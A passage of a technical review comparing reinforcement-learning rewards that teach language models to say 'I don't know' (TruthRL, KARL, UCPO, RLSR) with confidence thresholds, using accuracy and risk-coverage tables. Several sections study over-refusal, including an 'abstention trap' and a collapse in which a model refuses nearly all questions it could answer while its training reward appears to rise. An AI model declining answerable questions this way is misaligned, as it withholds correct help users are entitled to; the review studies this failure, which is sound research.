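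Jin and colleagues tested that step directly. They trained the four models on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, tested them on TriviaQA, and measured confidence by how often sampled answers agreed. Average calibration error was 0.085 before repair. It was 0.111 after CFT, even with CFT's calibration weight tuned for each model, and 0.067 when CALM was used instead.

Leng and colleagues' evidence is broader, since a model can state its confidence in any kind of answer, but four of their six datasets are multiple choice. The other two, GSM8K and an object-counting task, ask for a number. When Llama wrote out its reasoning on the counting task, ECE was 0.29 with PPO-M and 0.37 with ordinary PPO. But accuracy was also higher with PPO-M, at 70.3% compared with 63.4%. Both models gave near-certain confidence scores on almost every question, so most of the apparent gain in calibration came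 from more correct answers.

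## Rewarding "I don't know" lowers the number of correct answers

Most of the methods so far keep the model answering every question. Abstention rewards let it decline, so some loss of overall accuracy is expected. The experiments measure how much accuracy falls and how many wrong answers the model avoids.

### A reward of +1, 0 or −1

The best-known method of this type is TruthRL (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026), first released in September 2025. It gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. By Chow's rule, guessing then has a higher expected reward than saying "I don't know" only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

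GRPO has no direct measure of that chance, only the results of the answers in a group. The table shows the scores it assigns in three groups of eight, each with two abstentions. The last column shows an abstention's score under accuracy-only training, which treats it as a wrong answer.

| Group | Right answer | Abstention | Wrong answer | Abstention, accuracy-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 right, 6 wrong | – | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0 |
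| 1 right, 5 wrong | +2.12 | +0.71 | −0.71 | −0.38 |
| 5 right, 1 wrong | +0.71 | −0.71 | −2.12 | −1.29 |

When no sample is right, TruthRL makes abstaining more likely, while under accuracy-only training the model learns nothing from the group. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) calculate in *TIAR* that the group's average reward is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the group size. An abstention therefore scores below average only if right answers outnumber wrong ones. Wei and colleagues describe every group with an abstention and at least one right answer as discouraging abstention, which isn't quite true, as the second row shows. But a lone right answer still gets a much higher score than an abstention, and in Wei and colleagues' training run, abstentions did become rarer in groups with at least one right answer.

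### Two baselines, two conclusions

Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets. They gave the models retrieved documents in some tests and had them answer from memory in others. The table compares TruthRL with the same training under an accuracy-only reward, and with the original model given only a prompt that allowed "I don't know".

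| Model and test | Training | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, CRAG with documents | None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 92.3% | 52.9% |
| Llama, CRAG with documents | Accuracy-only | 60.3% | 39.5% | 99.8% | 60.4% |
| Llama, CRAG with documents | TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 76.0% | 74.5% |
| Qwen, four benchmarks from memory | None | 22.7% | 61.4% | 84.1% | 27.0% |
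| Qwen, four benchmarks from memory | Accuracy-only | 28.6% | 70.6% | 99.2% | 28.8% |
| Qwen, four benchmarks from memory | TruthRL | 18.6% | 12.9% | 31.5% | 59.0% |

Compared with accuracy-only training, TruthRL lowered Llama's share of correct answers by 3.7 points and its share of wrong answers by 20.1 points. Qwen's share of correct answers fell by 10.0 points, a drop of more than a third, and its share of wrong answers fell by 57.7 points. Both models gave between five and six fewer wrong answers for each correct answer lost.

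Llama's accuracy on CRAG rose by 7.8 points compared with the untrained model, so whether TruthRL appears to lower accuracy depends on the baseline. The untrained model is the relevant baseline for a developer deciding whether to train, and the accuracy-only model for one choosing between rewards. Wei and colleagues write that TruthRL increases accuracy, particularly when the model has documents. Averaged over the four benchmarks, however, only Llama with documents improved on the untrained model, by 6.7 points. The other three combinations of model and setting lost between 1.0 and 4.1 points. Compared with accuracy-only training, all four lost between 5.7 and 10.3 points.

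### Changing the reward for abstaining

If abstaining earns r instead of 0, guessing has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + r)/2. Wei and colleagues tested three values of r with Llama on CRAG, again giving the model documents.

| Abstention reward | Break-even chance | Right | Wrong | Declined | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
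| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 68.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 74.5% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 76.2% |

Raising the reward for "I don't know" from −0.5 to 0 reduced right answers by only 1.1 points and wrong answers by 7.5. Raising it again to 0.5 reduced right answers by 6.1 points and wrong answers by only 3.6. This pattern is expected from the break-even figures, because the second increase discourages answers that have a 50% to 75% chance of being right, and most of those would be correct.

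Wei and colleagues prefer the neutral reward because it gave the highest net score (right answers minus wrong ones). But the net score is the average of that reward over the test questions, so it favours the model trained on it. If each "I don't know" earned half a point on the test, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would come first, with 51.6 points per 100 questions against 49.2 for the model trained with the neutral reward.

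### Mathematics and general reasoning

Wei and colleagues tested the CRAG-trained TruthRL model on the GSM8K word problems to see whether learning to abstain damages other skills. It scored 84.6%, compared with 83.0% for the untrained model, and declined only 2.7% of the questions. The gain is small enough to be due to chance, but the results show no sign of a loss. The test did not include an accuracy-only model for comparison.

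In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 19,200 questions from Natural Questions (NQ), using either accuracy-only rewards or TruthRL's. On GSM8K, Llama scored 85.5% with TruthRL's reward and 85.2% without it, while Qwen scored 88.5% with it and 91.4% without it.

The loss was much larger on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, where both models scored about 10 points lower with TruthRL's reward than with accuracy-only training. Llama's share of wrong answers also fell by 18 points. Qwen's fell by only 5.5, and its selective accuracy barely rose, from 71.6% to 72.9%. This small rise suggests that Qwen chose which questions to decline only slightly better than at random, unless its answers had also got worse.

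### The abstention trap

Gao and colleagues' results on NQ were also much less favourable to TruthRL's reward than Wei and colleagues' were. The models answered from memory, without written reasoning. KARL, in the table, is Gao and colleagues' method.

| Model | Reward | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Accuracy-only | 56.3% | 43.7% | 100% | 56.3% |
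| Llama | TruthRL's | 34.9% | 11.5% | 46.4% | 75.2% |
| Llama | KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 59.4% | 71.9% |
| Qwen | Accuracy-only | 37.0% | 63.0% | 100% | 37.0% |
| Qwen | TruthRL's | 11.9% | 5.1% | 17.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen | KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 50.5% | 52.1% |

TruthRL's reward lowered Llama's share of correct answers by 21.4 points and Qwen's by 25.1. For each correct answer lost, Llama gave only 1.5 fewer wrong answers and Qwen only 2.3 fewer. Both models also gave fewer correct answers than before training, when Llama scored 38.7% and Qwen 23.0%, so the drop here appears whichever baseline is used.

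Gao and colleagues trace the problem to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Early in training, these were the most common of the groups that affect how often the model abstains. Each one makes abstaining more likely, and lowering the abstention reward doesn't help because GRPO normalizes rewards within each group. When a group has only two reward values, the normalized scores depend only on how many samples received each value. In a group of two abstentions and six wrong answers, each abstention scores +1.73 whether abstaining earns 0 or −0.9.

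The model can therefore learn to abstain before it has learned to answer better. Once all eight samples for a question are abstentions, they earn the same reward, and that question provides no learning signal for GRPO. Gao and colleagues call this the abstention trap. With batches of 64 questions, the model soon abstained on every question and stopped learning. Larger batches prevented this, but accuracy still dropped sharply at the start of training.

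In KARL, abstaining earns +1 if none of the eight samples in the group is right, and −1, the same as a wrong answer, if any of them is. In the first stage of training, half the questions use this reward and the other half use an accuracy-only reward. In the second stage, all the questions use KARL's reward.

KARL gave more right answers than TruthRL's reward, but also more wrong ones. If the other seven samples are all attempts, KARL's reward favors guessing once the chance of being right exceeds about 20%, compared with 50% under TruthRL's. Gao and colleagues describe KARL as preserving accuracy, which is true compared with the untrained models on NQ. But its accuracy was 13.6 points below that of accuracy-only training for Llama and 10.7 points below for Qwen. For Qwen, KARL's net score on NQ was also lower than TruthRL's, at 2.1 against 6.8.

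Pan and colleagues adjust the score for abstaining after GRPO has normalized the rewards. They raise it on questions where most attempts fail and lower it where most succeed. Average accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 72.7% with TruthRL's reward, so the adjustment doesn't seem to lower accuracy further. They ran each method once and didn't include a model trained only for accuracy in the comparison.

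Training can also fail in the opposite way, producing a model that never abstains, because GRPO can reinforce abstention only if the model sometimes abstains. When Gao and colleagues used the accuracy-only reward in the first stage, Llama stopped abstaining entirely and never started again in the second stage.

The grader used in training also affects how many correct answers the model gives. Wei and colleagues normally used a language model to judge answers. When they used a simple rule-based check instead, the trained Llama model answered essentially none of the CRAG questions correctly, got 3.6% wrong, and declined the rest. Such checks can reject correct answers that are worded unexpectedly, which makes attempts look less likely to succeed than they are.

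### When nothing pulls the model back

GRPO training usually includes a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the starting model. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove that even with this penalty, a model that used to answer most questions can end up refusing them all.

Let a be the probability that the model answers a question, and let v be the log-odds, ln(a/(1 − a)). If answering earns m on average and abstaining earns 0, training pushes v by

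a(1 − a) × [m − β(v − v₀)]

Here v₀ is the starting value of v, and β is the strength of the KL penalty. The first term in the brackets comes from the reward, and the second pulls the model back towards its starting behaviour. Both are multiplied by a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand, so both shrink towards zero as the model gets close to always refusing.

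If the model had a separate v for every question, this would only slow learning, and each v would settle near the right decision provided the penalty was weak. In Che and colleagues' analysis, collapse requires questions to share a limited internal signal, so that training on one question also changes v for the others. Suppose two thirds of the training questions have a 10% chance of success and the rest have 90%. With rewards of +1 and −1, answering earns an average of −0.8 on each hard question and +0.8 on each easy one, or −0.27 overall. If training mainly changes the model's general willingness to answer, the hard questions outweigh the easy ones and the model starts refusing both. The average reward rises from −0.27 towards 0 as this happens, so the training curve appears to show improvement.

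Che and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on a deliberately hard mixture of factual questions. The model's first token had to be a marker for either answering or refusing. On 500 held-out questions that it could reliably answer, its median probability of choosing to answer fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, in all three runs. When forced to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control that removed the reward signal from the hard training questions, the median stayed at 1.000.

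In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps and barely answered for about 6,000 steps. It then partly recovered. Its median probability of answering returned to 1.0, but the mean reached only 0.65.

TruthRL did not collapse in this way. Che and colleagues suggest that collapse happens only if answering every question loses points on average in training, which may not be true when the model has documents to read. The test results fit this explanation. With documents, the untrained Llama model gave more right than wrong answers on CRAG, and TruthRL's coverage stayed at 76%. Without documents, the untrained Qwen model was right on 31% of CRAG questions and wrong on 48%, and TruthRL's coverage fell to 34%. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, both models began with more wrong than right answers on NQ. However, part of TruthRL's drop to 34% is what the reward is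 meant to produce, since a model that knows less should decline more questions.

Che and colleagues recommend making the model answer every question during training, with rewards for correctness and accurate confidence, and withholding low-confidence answers only when the model is in use. By their analysis, the correctness reward should weigh more than the Brier penalty, but RLCR weights them equally. With twice the weight on correctness, the small model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69% on the same type of mixture. They read the model's confidence from its internal activations, so these runs don't show that stated confidence would work as well.

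### Does a larger model lose less?

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the reward for abstaining for two models, IBM's Granite-3.3 with 2 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 4 billion. They trained and tested both models on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. Each table cell gives the percentages of questions the model got right, got wrong and declined to answer.

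| Abstention reward | Break-even chance | Granite, 2 billion | Qwen3, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

With a reward of 0 for saying "I don't know", the smaller model, Granite, answered 34 percentage points fewer questions correctly than with a reward of −0.5. The larger model answered 5 points fewer correctly. At a reward of 0.3, Granite declined every question. Jha and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust to abstention rewards. The test set had only about 100 questions, so each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, but Granite's drop is far too large to be chance.

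Size may not be the reason, though. The two models come from different developers, and Granite was also less accurate. At 49%, it was just below the break-even point for a reward of 0, so if it couldn't tell its good guesses from its bad ones, declining every question would have earned about as much reward as answering every question. Qwen3 started above that point. It was also good at choosing which questions to answer, since at a reward of 0.3, 82% of its answers were correct.

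Wei and colleagues' results don't show a consistent effect of model size either. On CRAG with documents, TruthRL training raised accuracy by 1.9 points for a 3-billion-parameter Llama but lowered it by 7.0 points for a Qwen model of the same size, compared with the same models without that training. It raised accuracy by 2.0 points for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen and lowered it by 0.6 points for a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

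### Lost ability or fewer attempts

Llama's 3.7-point loss on CRAG could mean that it got worse at answering, that it declined questions it could have got right, or both. Telling these apart requires knowing how often it would be right on the 24% of questions it declined. If forced guesses on those were right 15% of the time, its accuracy on all questions would equal the accuracy-only model's 60.3%. At 5% it would have lost ability, and at 30% it would have gained some. For Qwen's 10-point loss, the break-even rate is also about 15%. Wei and colleagues' main results count only the answers the models chose to give, so they can't show whether ability fell, stayed the same or rose.

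TruthRL raised selective accuracy from 60.4% to 74.5%, but the accuracy-only model might do as well if it also answered only the 76% of questions it was most confident about. Zhang and colleagues make this kind of comparison at equal coverage. There is good evidence that TruthRL doesn't abstain at random. On a subset of CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, it declined 84.5%, compared with 24% overall. This shows that it can detect some questions it has little chance of answering correctly, but not whether it could have answered the others it declined.

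*DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark of questions with retrieved documents, has the same gap. Two models trained to abstain when the documents lack the answer, Trust-Align 3B and 7B, scored 22.7% and 24.5% on answerable questions, compared with 49.1% and 57.9% for their baselines. Much of the drop came from the trained models declining questions that other models answered correctly. The benchmark also accepts answers from memory, which Trust-Align's training discouraged. Another model's correct answer doesn't prove that the declining model still knew it.

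Che and colleagues' forced-answer test can distinguish accuracy lost to refusals from accuracy lost to a decline in ability. Their small model had nearly stopped answering questions that it could still get right at least 94% of the time when forced to answer, so almost all of its lost accuracy on those questions came from refusing. But they designed the training mixture to cause a collapse and reduced abstention to a choice between two tokens. In ordinary abstention training, accuracy falls by only a few points, and a small decline in ability could easily go unnoticed without the same test.

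## Comparing trained abstention with a confidence threshold at equal coverage

An accuracy-only model that withheld its least confident answers might match TruthRL's selective accuracy. In a paper published in October 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested this directly by comparing abstention-trained models with a confidence threshold at matched coverage. Coverage has to match because, in their hypothetical example, selective accuracy alone would rank a model that answers 5% of questions at 99% accuracy above one that answers 80% at 90%.

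### Splitting risk into two parts

At a fixed coverage, a system can make fewer errors than the original model only by answering some questions better or by withholding more wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues express this as an exact equation by comparing the original model's answer to each of N questions with the new system's answer or abstention.

Suppose the original model makes E errors. The new system corrects F of them, turns B right answers into wrong ones, and abstains on W questions that the original model got wrong. The number of errors left is

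E − (F − B) − W

Dividing by the number of questions answered gives the risk at coverage c:

r(c) = r₀/c − G − D × (1 − c)/c

Here r₀ is E/N, the original model's error rate when it answers everything. G is answering ability, the net number of corrected answers divided by the number of questions answered. D is distinguishing ability, the share of withheld questions that the original model got wrong.

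Suppose an original model gets 60 of 100 questions right. A trained version declines 20 questions, 16 of which the original got wrong. On the other 80, it corrects six of the original's errors but gets two questions wrong that the original got right. It makes 40 − 4 − 16 = 20 errors in 80 answers, a risk of 25%. In the equation, r₀/c is 50%, G subtracts 5 points, and D, at 80%, subtracts another 20.

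A threshold on the original model leaves its answers unchanged, so G is zero. With the same D of 80%, the risk would be 30%. It would fall to 25% only if all 20 withheld answers were wrong.

In the equation, each abstention is scored by whether the original model's answer was correct. An abstention therefore counts as good even if the model learned the answer during training but still declines to give it. G also covers only the questions the new system answers, so it does not measure the change in accuracy at full coverage.

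### The models and the methods

The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, the last with its long reasoning switched on. The questions came from Natural Questions (NQ), TriviaQA and PopQA, which covers both well-known and obscure subjects, and the models answered them from memory. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model for each of the nine pairs of model and dataset, using 5,000 or 10,000 questions, and tested it on 3,610 to 11,313 others. Each model gave one answer per question, choosing the most likely token at every step.

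One language model judged the answers during training and a different one graded the test, so a model could not raise its test score by exploiting quirks of the training judge. The test judge agreed with human labels on 91% of 300 outputs. In 25 of its 27 mistakes, it failed to credit a right answer.

Zhang and colleagues tested three kinds of abstention training. One was a version of the supervised method introduced in *R-Tuning* (2023). In their version, the model learns to write the reference answer followed by "I am sure" if the original model answered correctly, or "I am unsure" if it didn't. At test time, "unsure" counts as an abstention. They also trained models with TruthRL, using abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5.

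The third method comes from Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *UCPO*. It adjusts the incentive to abstain during training. UCPO normalizes the rewards for right and wrong answers without including the abstentions. An abstention then gets the score of a right answer multiplied by

γ = (1 − u) × w/(u + w) − u × r/(r + w)

where r, w and u are the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions in the group. With three right answers, three wrong ones and two abstentions, γ is about 0.33. With one right, one wrong and six abstentions, it is −0.34, so the model gets a push back towards answering once it abstains too often. UCPO skips questions on which the attempts are all right or all wrong.

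In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, Llama trained with UCPO correctly answered 81% of the questions it attempted on MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test, compared with 71% after accuracy-only training. Because it declined roughly a quarter of the questions, their figures imply an overall accuracy of about 60%, 11 points below the model trained only for accuracy. Zeng and colleagues did not compare the two models at equal coverage.

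Zhang and colleagues compare these methods with two systems that make the model answer every question and then withhold the low-confidence answers. The first applies a confidence threshold to the original model. The second, called TAPS ("Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select"), does the same after training the model only for accuracy. Both systems take their confidence scores from an external estimator. The main results use two estimators: a probe that reads the model's internal activations, and semantic entropy, which measures agreement among ten additional sampled answers.

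### Risk at equal coverage

The table gives the percentage of released answers that were wrong, averaged over the nine pairs. In each row, the thresholded systems answer the same share of questions as the abstention-trained model.

| Abstention training | Trained model | Original, semantic entropy | Original, probe | TAPS, semantic entropy | TAPS, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0 | 23.6 | 24.8 | 22.8 | 20.9 |
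| TruthRL, reward 0.5 | 28.1 | 31.4 | 31.5 | 27.5 | 26.0 |
| TruthRL, reward 0 | 26.9 | 31.3 | 31.5 | 27.4 | 26.0 |
| TruthRL, reward −0.5 | 27.3 | 31.0 | 31.2 | 27.0 | 25.9 |
| UCPO | 32.0 | 24.6 | 26.1 | 25.5 | 22.6 |

TruthRL, with its usual reward of 0, had a mean risk of 26.9%, clearly lower than the thresholded original model's 31.3%. Accuracy-only training eliminated that difference. TAPS with a probe had a risk of 26.0%, slightly lower than TruthRL's.

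R-Tuning and UCPO did much worse. TAPS with a probe had 8.1 points less risk than R-Tuning and 9.4 points less than UCPO, and even the original model with a threshold beat both. UCPO's weakest results were on PopQA, where its two Qwen models answered 37% and 41% of the questions and got 61% and 72% of those wrong. The original Qwen models were wrong on roughly four fifths of PopQA, so for many questions every attempt was probably wrong. UCPO skips those questions in training, so its models may have had little chance to learn to decline them.

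The advantage of TAPS with a probe over TruthRL is less certain. Across the three abstention rewards, TAPS had the lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its risk averaged 1.5 points lower over all 27. On Qwen3-8B, it had the lower risk in all nine comparisons, by 5.1 points on average. On the two instruction-tuned models, it had the lower risk in only 8 of 18, and its mean risk was 0.3 points higher than TruthRL's.

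The 27 comparisons also use each of the nine accuracy-trained models three times, so they provide less evidence than 27 independent comparisons would. Some of the gaps are small given the number of answers. On NQ, TruthRL's Qwen2.5 model answered about 1,800 questions, and its risk was 2.0 points higher than TAPS's. If the two sets of errors were independent, the margin of error on that difference would be about 3 points. The results suggest that TAPS is about as good as TruthRL on ordinary instruction-tuned models, but it is hard to tell from one example whether TAPS is generally better on reasoning models.

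### Abstention training mostly improves the answers

For Qwen2.5 on TriviaQA, TruthRL beat the thresholded original model because it answered better, and the two were almost equally good at deciding what to withhold. At TruthRL's coverage of 72.7%, the original model's error rate of 39.8% makes the first term of the equation 54.7%. TruthRL reduced this by 6.1 points by answering better and by 32.4 points by withholding errors, which left a risk of 16.2%. The threshold on semantic entropy reduced it by 32.6 points, all by withholding errors, which left a risk of 22.1%.

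The same was true on average. Of the questions TruthRL declined, the original model had got 84.3% wrong. At the same coverage, the figure was 84.6% for semantic entropy, 74.8% for P(True), and 59.5% for the average probability of the answer's tokens. It would have been about 55% if questions were declined at random, based on the original models' average error rate implied by the published figures. Token probability was hardly better than chance, so if it had been the only baseline, TruthRL would have appeared much better at selecting which questions to decline.

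TruthRL's remaining advantage came from its answers. Its answering ability was positive in all nine pairs and averaged 5.1%. This is not very surprising, because TruthRL gives its highest reward for a right answer, so it also trains accuracy. Comparing it with an untrained model therefore counts the improvement from accuracy training as an effect of abstention training.

TruthRL gives fewer correct answers, but these figures show no sign of an overall loss of ability, compared with the original model, on the questions it chose to answer. It corrected more answers than it spoiled, by a net 2.8 per 100 test questions on average. Accuracy-only training raised full-coverage accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 points. The difference doesn't show that TruthRL learned less, because its count leaves out anything it learned about the questions it declined. Finding out whether it did would require a forced-answer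 test like the one Che and colleagues ran.

### Better answers, weaker confidence signals

Accuracy-only training lowered risk in 81 of 90 comparisons with the original model at equal coverage, by an average of 3.6 points. But it often made the model's own confidence signals less informative, especially in Llama. On NQ and TriviaQA, Llama's AUROC fell substantially for token probability, P(True) and semantic entropy. The probe was less affected, probably because Zhang and colleagues fitted a new one to each trained model.

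Higher accuracy usually outweighed the weaker ranking. AURC fell (improved) in 28 of the 36 combinations of nine pairs and four confidence estimators. Under the AUGRC formula, if accuracy rises from 60% to 64%, AUROC can fall from 0.80 to about 0.73 before AUGRC gets worse.

The damage can be much larger for a user who wants only the most reliable answers. For Qwen2.5 on NQ, with semantic entropy as the estimator, accuracy-only training lowered risk from 46.3% to 43.3% when the model answered about half the questions. When it answered only 15%, the same training raised risk from 19.8% to 36.9%. This may be because the trained model repeats itself more. If all ten samples agree on a large share of questions, right or wrong, semantic entropy gives those questions the same score, and a stricter threshold can't separate them. With a probe as the estimator, training lowered risk at 15% coverage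 from 28.2% to 23.8%, which is still worse than the original model's 19.8% with semantic entropy.

Training only for accuracy therefore also has a drawback, which full-coverage accuracy doesn't measure. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their approach could use fewer resources and be more robust if post-training preserved calibration, since it would depend less on fitting a new estimator.

### An abrupt drop in coverage

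A developer can adjust a confidence threshold to get any coverage from one trained model. The natural equivalent for TruthRL is to change the abstention reward and retrain. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5 on each dataset with abstention rewards of −1, −0.9, −0.75, −0.5 and 0.

When the reward for abstaining was −1, the same as for a wrong answer, the models answered nearly everything. At −0.9, coverage dropped sharply. Further increases in the reward changed coverage only a little, and not always in the expected direction. By Chow's rule, a model rewarded −0.9 for abstaining should abstain only when its answer has less than a 5% chance of being right, so the stated incentive doesn't explain the size of the drop. The drop does fit Gao and colleagues' explanation that, in a group with no correct answers, GRPO's normalization gives abstentions the same score however small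 their advantage over a wrong answer.

In the main experiments, too, changing the reward gave little control over coverage. Across rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, coverage varied by less than 5 points in eight of the nine pairs. In the ninth, Llama on PopQA, coverage moved in the wrong direction, rising from 38% at the lowest reward to 46% at the highest. But in Wei and colleagues' experiments with retrieved documents, raising the reward from −0.5 to 0.5 lowered Llama's coverage from 85% to 66%.

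A developer can also add a confidence threshold to an abstention-trained model, but only to make it answer less often, because the model gives no answer to the questions it declines. Zhang and colleagues tried this with TruthRL and a probe on Qwen3-8B. On TriviaQA, the risk-coverage curve of TruthRL with a probe was almost the same as that of TAPS. On NQ and PopQA, TruthRL with a probe matched or beat TAPS at low coverage, while TAPS was better near TruthRL's normal coverage. So when both systems can use a probe, abstention training may still help a user who wants few but reliable answers, even on Qwen3-8B, where TAPS had its largest lead.

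### Labels, extra samples and larger models

Both main estimators require extra work. Semantic entropy requires generating ten extra answers to every question and comparing their meanings. The probe adds almost no computation when used, but someone first has to grade a large set of the model's answers. Zhang and colleagues fitted each probe on questions from the same dataset as the test, which is the easiest case.

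Two other studies suggest that confidence thresholds work less well when they are calibrated on one dataset and used on another. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Moon compared a threshold on P(True) scores, recalibrated on graded answers, with a simple instruction to reply with an answer or "I abstain". When Moon recalibrated the scores on the test questions themselves, the threshold clearly did better than the instruction at a required confidence of 50%. When Moon recalibrated on TriviaQA and tested on PopQA, the threshold did worse at a required confidence of 75%.

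Matched coverage uses only the order of the confidence scores, so it doesn't show whether a threshold keeps its meaning on new questions. A user who wants at most one error in ten needs a threshold that does. The instruction did not give users this control either. It raised abstention from 20% to 91% at a required confidence of 75%, and the models then abstained about equally often whether the prompt asked for 50% or 90%.

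In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) used four variants of reinforcement learning to train a larger model, Qwen3-14B, to abstain. They also left the original model unchanged and trained a second component, a selector, to judge its answers. On TriviaQA, one reinforcement learning variant answered 31.0% of the questions, and 25.7% of those answers were wrong. The selector released answers to 30.9% of the questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong.

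That is close to a comparison at matched coverage, and it favours the external selector by a wide margin. However, the selector was trained on 2,000 questions, while the reinforcement learning runs used only 504, and each figure combines two confidence thresholds. The selector also transferred poorly to NQ, which it had not been trained on. It released answers to 9.5% of the questions there, and 43% of those answers were wrong. Under the study's penalties for errors, never answering would have scored higher.

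Moon cites contrary evidence from experiments by Mohamadi and colleagues (2025), in which models trained for one particular penalty beat an external threshold when that penalty was high. Zhang and colleagues tested only models of up to 8 billion parameters, and only on short factual questions answered from memory. They leave larger models, retrieved documents and agents to future work.

They also did not test models trained with a confidence reward such as RLCR's. They mention calibration training as a possible source of confidence for TAPS, but no experiment compares an RLCR model with a probe-equipped model trained only for accuracy at equal coverage.

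### Training on the risk-coverage curve itself

*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to that experiment. It mainly aims to train a model directly for a better risk-coverage curve. Its method, reinforcement learning for selection reward (RLSR), turns the area under that curve (AURC) into a reward for individual answers.

During training, RLSR pools 1,536 answers to different questions and ranks them by stated confidence. An answer in position k from the bottom of n answers gets the weight

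α = 1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/(n − k + 1)

A right answer adds its weight, α, to the reward, and a wrong answer subtracts it. With four answers, the weights from least to most confident are 0.25, 0.58, 1.08 and 2.08, so the reward depends mostly on whether the most confident answers are right.

The reward is not a proper scoring rule. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected reward of α(2p − 1). This is highest at the top of the ranking for any answer with a better than even chance of being right, whether p is 60% or 99%, and at the bottom for any answer with a worse than even chance. Like RLCR, RLSR gives very little incentive to be right at the lowest confidence.

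Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA and on Big-Math. The first four result columns in the table show HotpotQA results, averaged over the original test and a version with some passages missing. Selective accuracy is the accuracy on the most confident 10% and 50% of answers.

| Training | AURC | Selective accuracy at 10% | Selective accuracy at 50% | ECE | AURC, six other datasets | AURC, mathematics after Big-Math |
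|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-only | 0.56 | 45.5% | 41.8% | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| RLCR | 0.51 | 53.5% | 50.4% | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| RLSR | 0.44 | 66.0% | 57.2% | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.24 |

RLSR had the best AURC in every column and on Llama-3.1-8B, but RLCR was much better calibrated. Luo and colleagues describe RLSR's risk at full coverage as comparable to that of the other two methods or slightly higher. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, all three models answered between 57% and 59% correctly. RLSR's gain in AURC came from ranking the answers better, and any loss of accuracy was small.

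Some of RLSR's lead depends on how the models generated their answers. When Luo and colleagues sampled answers with a little randomness and averaged five runs, AURC on HotpotQA was 0.478 for RLSR and 0.509 for RLCR. That gap of 0.031 is less than half the gap in the table.

The MedQA results also show that a model with a good curve may answer very few questions when the accuracy target is strict. Luo and colleagues set thresholds on one half of the questions to reach 75% accuracy and tested them on the other half. RLSR answered 3.0% of the questions and got 78.9% of those right (30 of 38). RLCR answered 1.4% and got 72.2% right (13 of 18). These counts are too small to separate the two methods. The accuracy-only model never reached the target, because even its most confident answers were right only 67% of the time.

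All these comparisons rely on the accuracy-only model's stated confidence, a weak baseline. Luo and colleagues also measured that model's confidence with an external estimator, the share of eight sampled answers that agreed with its main answer. This improved its AURC from 0.56 to 0.37 on HotpotQA and from 0.47 to 0.38 on the six other datasets, better in both cases than either RLSR or RLCR with stated confidence.

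Luo and colleagues then retrained the other two methods, RLSR and RLCR, using agreement between answers as the confidence score instead of a stated number. On HotpotQA, RLSR reached an AURC of 0.35, slightly better than the accuracy-only model, and RLCR reached 0.42. With the same estimator, accuracy-only training therefore beat the RLCR-style reward and nearly matched RLSR, which was designed for selective prediction. However, the accuracy-only model needed eight answers per question to do this, while a model that states its confidence needs one. The retrained RLCR model also differed from the usual version, which learns to state its confidence. They did not measure how well the usual version ranks its answers when it can also use agreement between eight samples.
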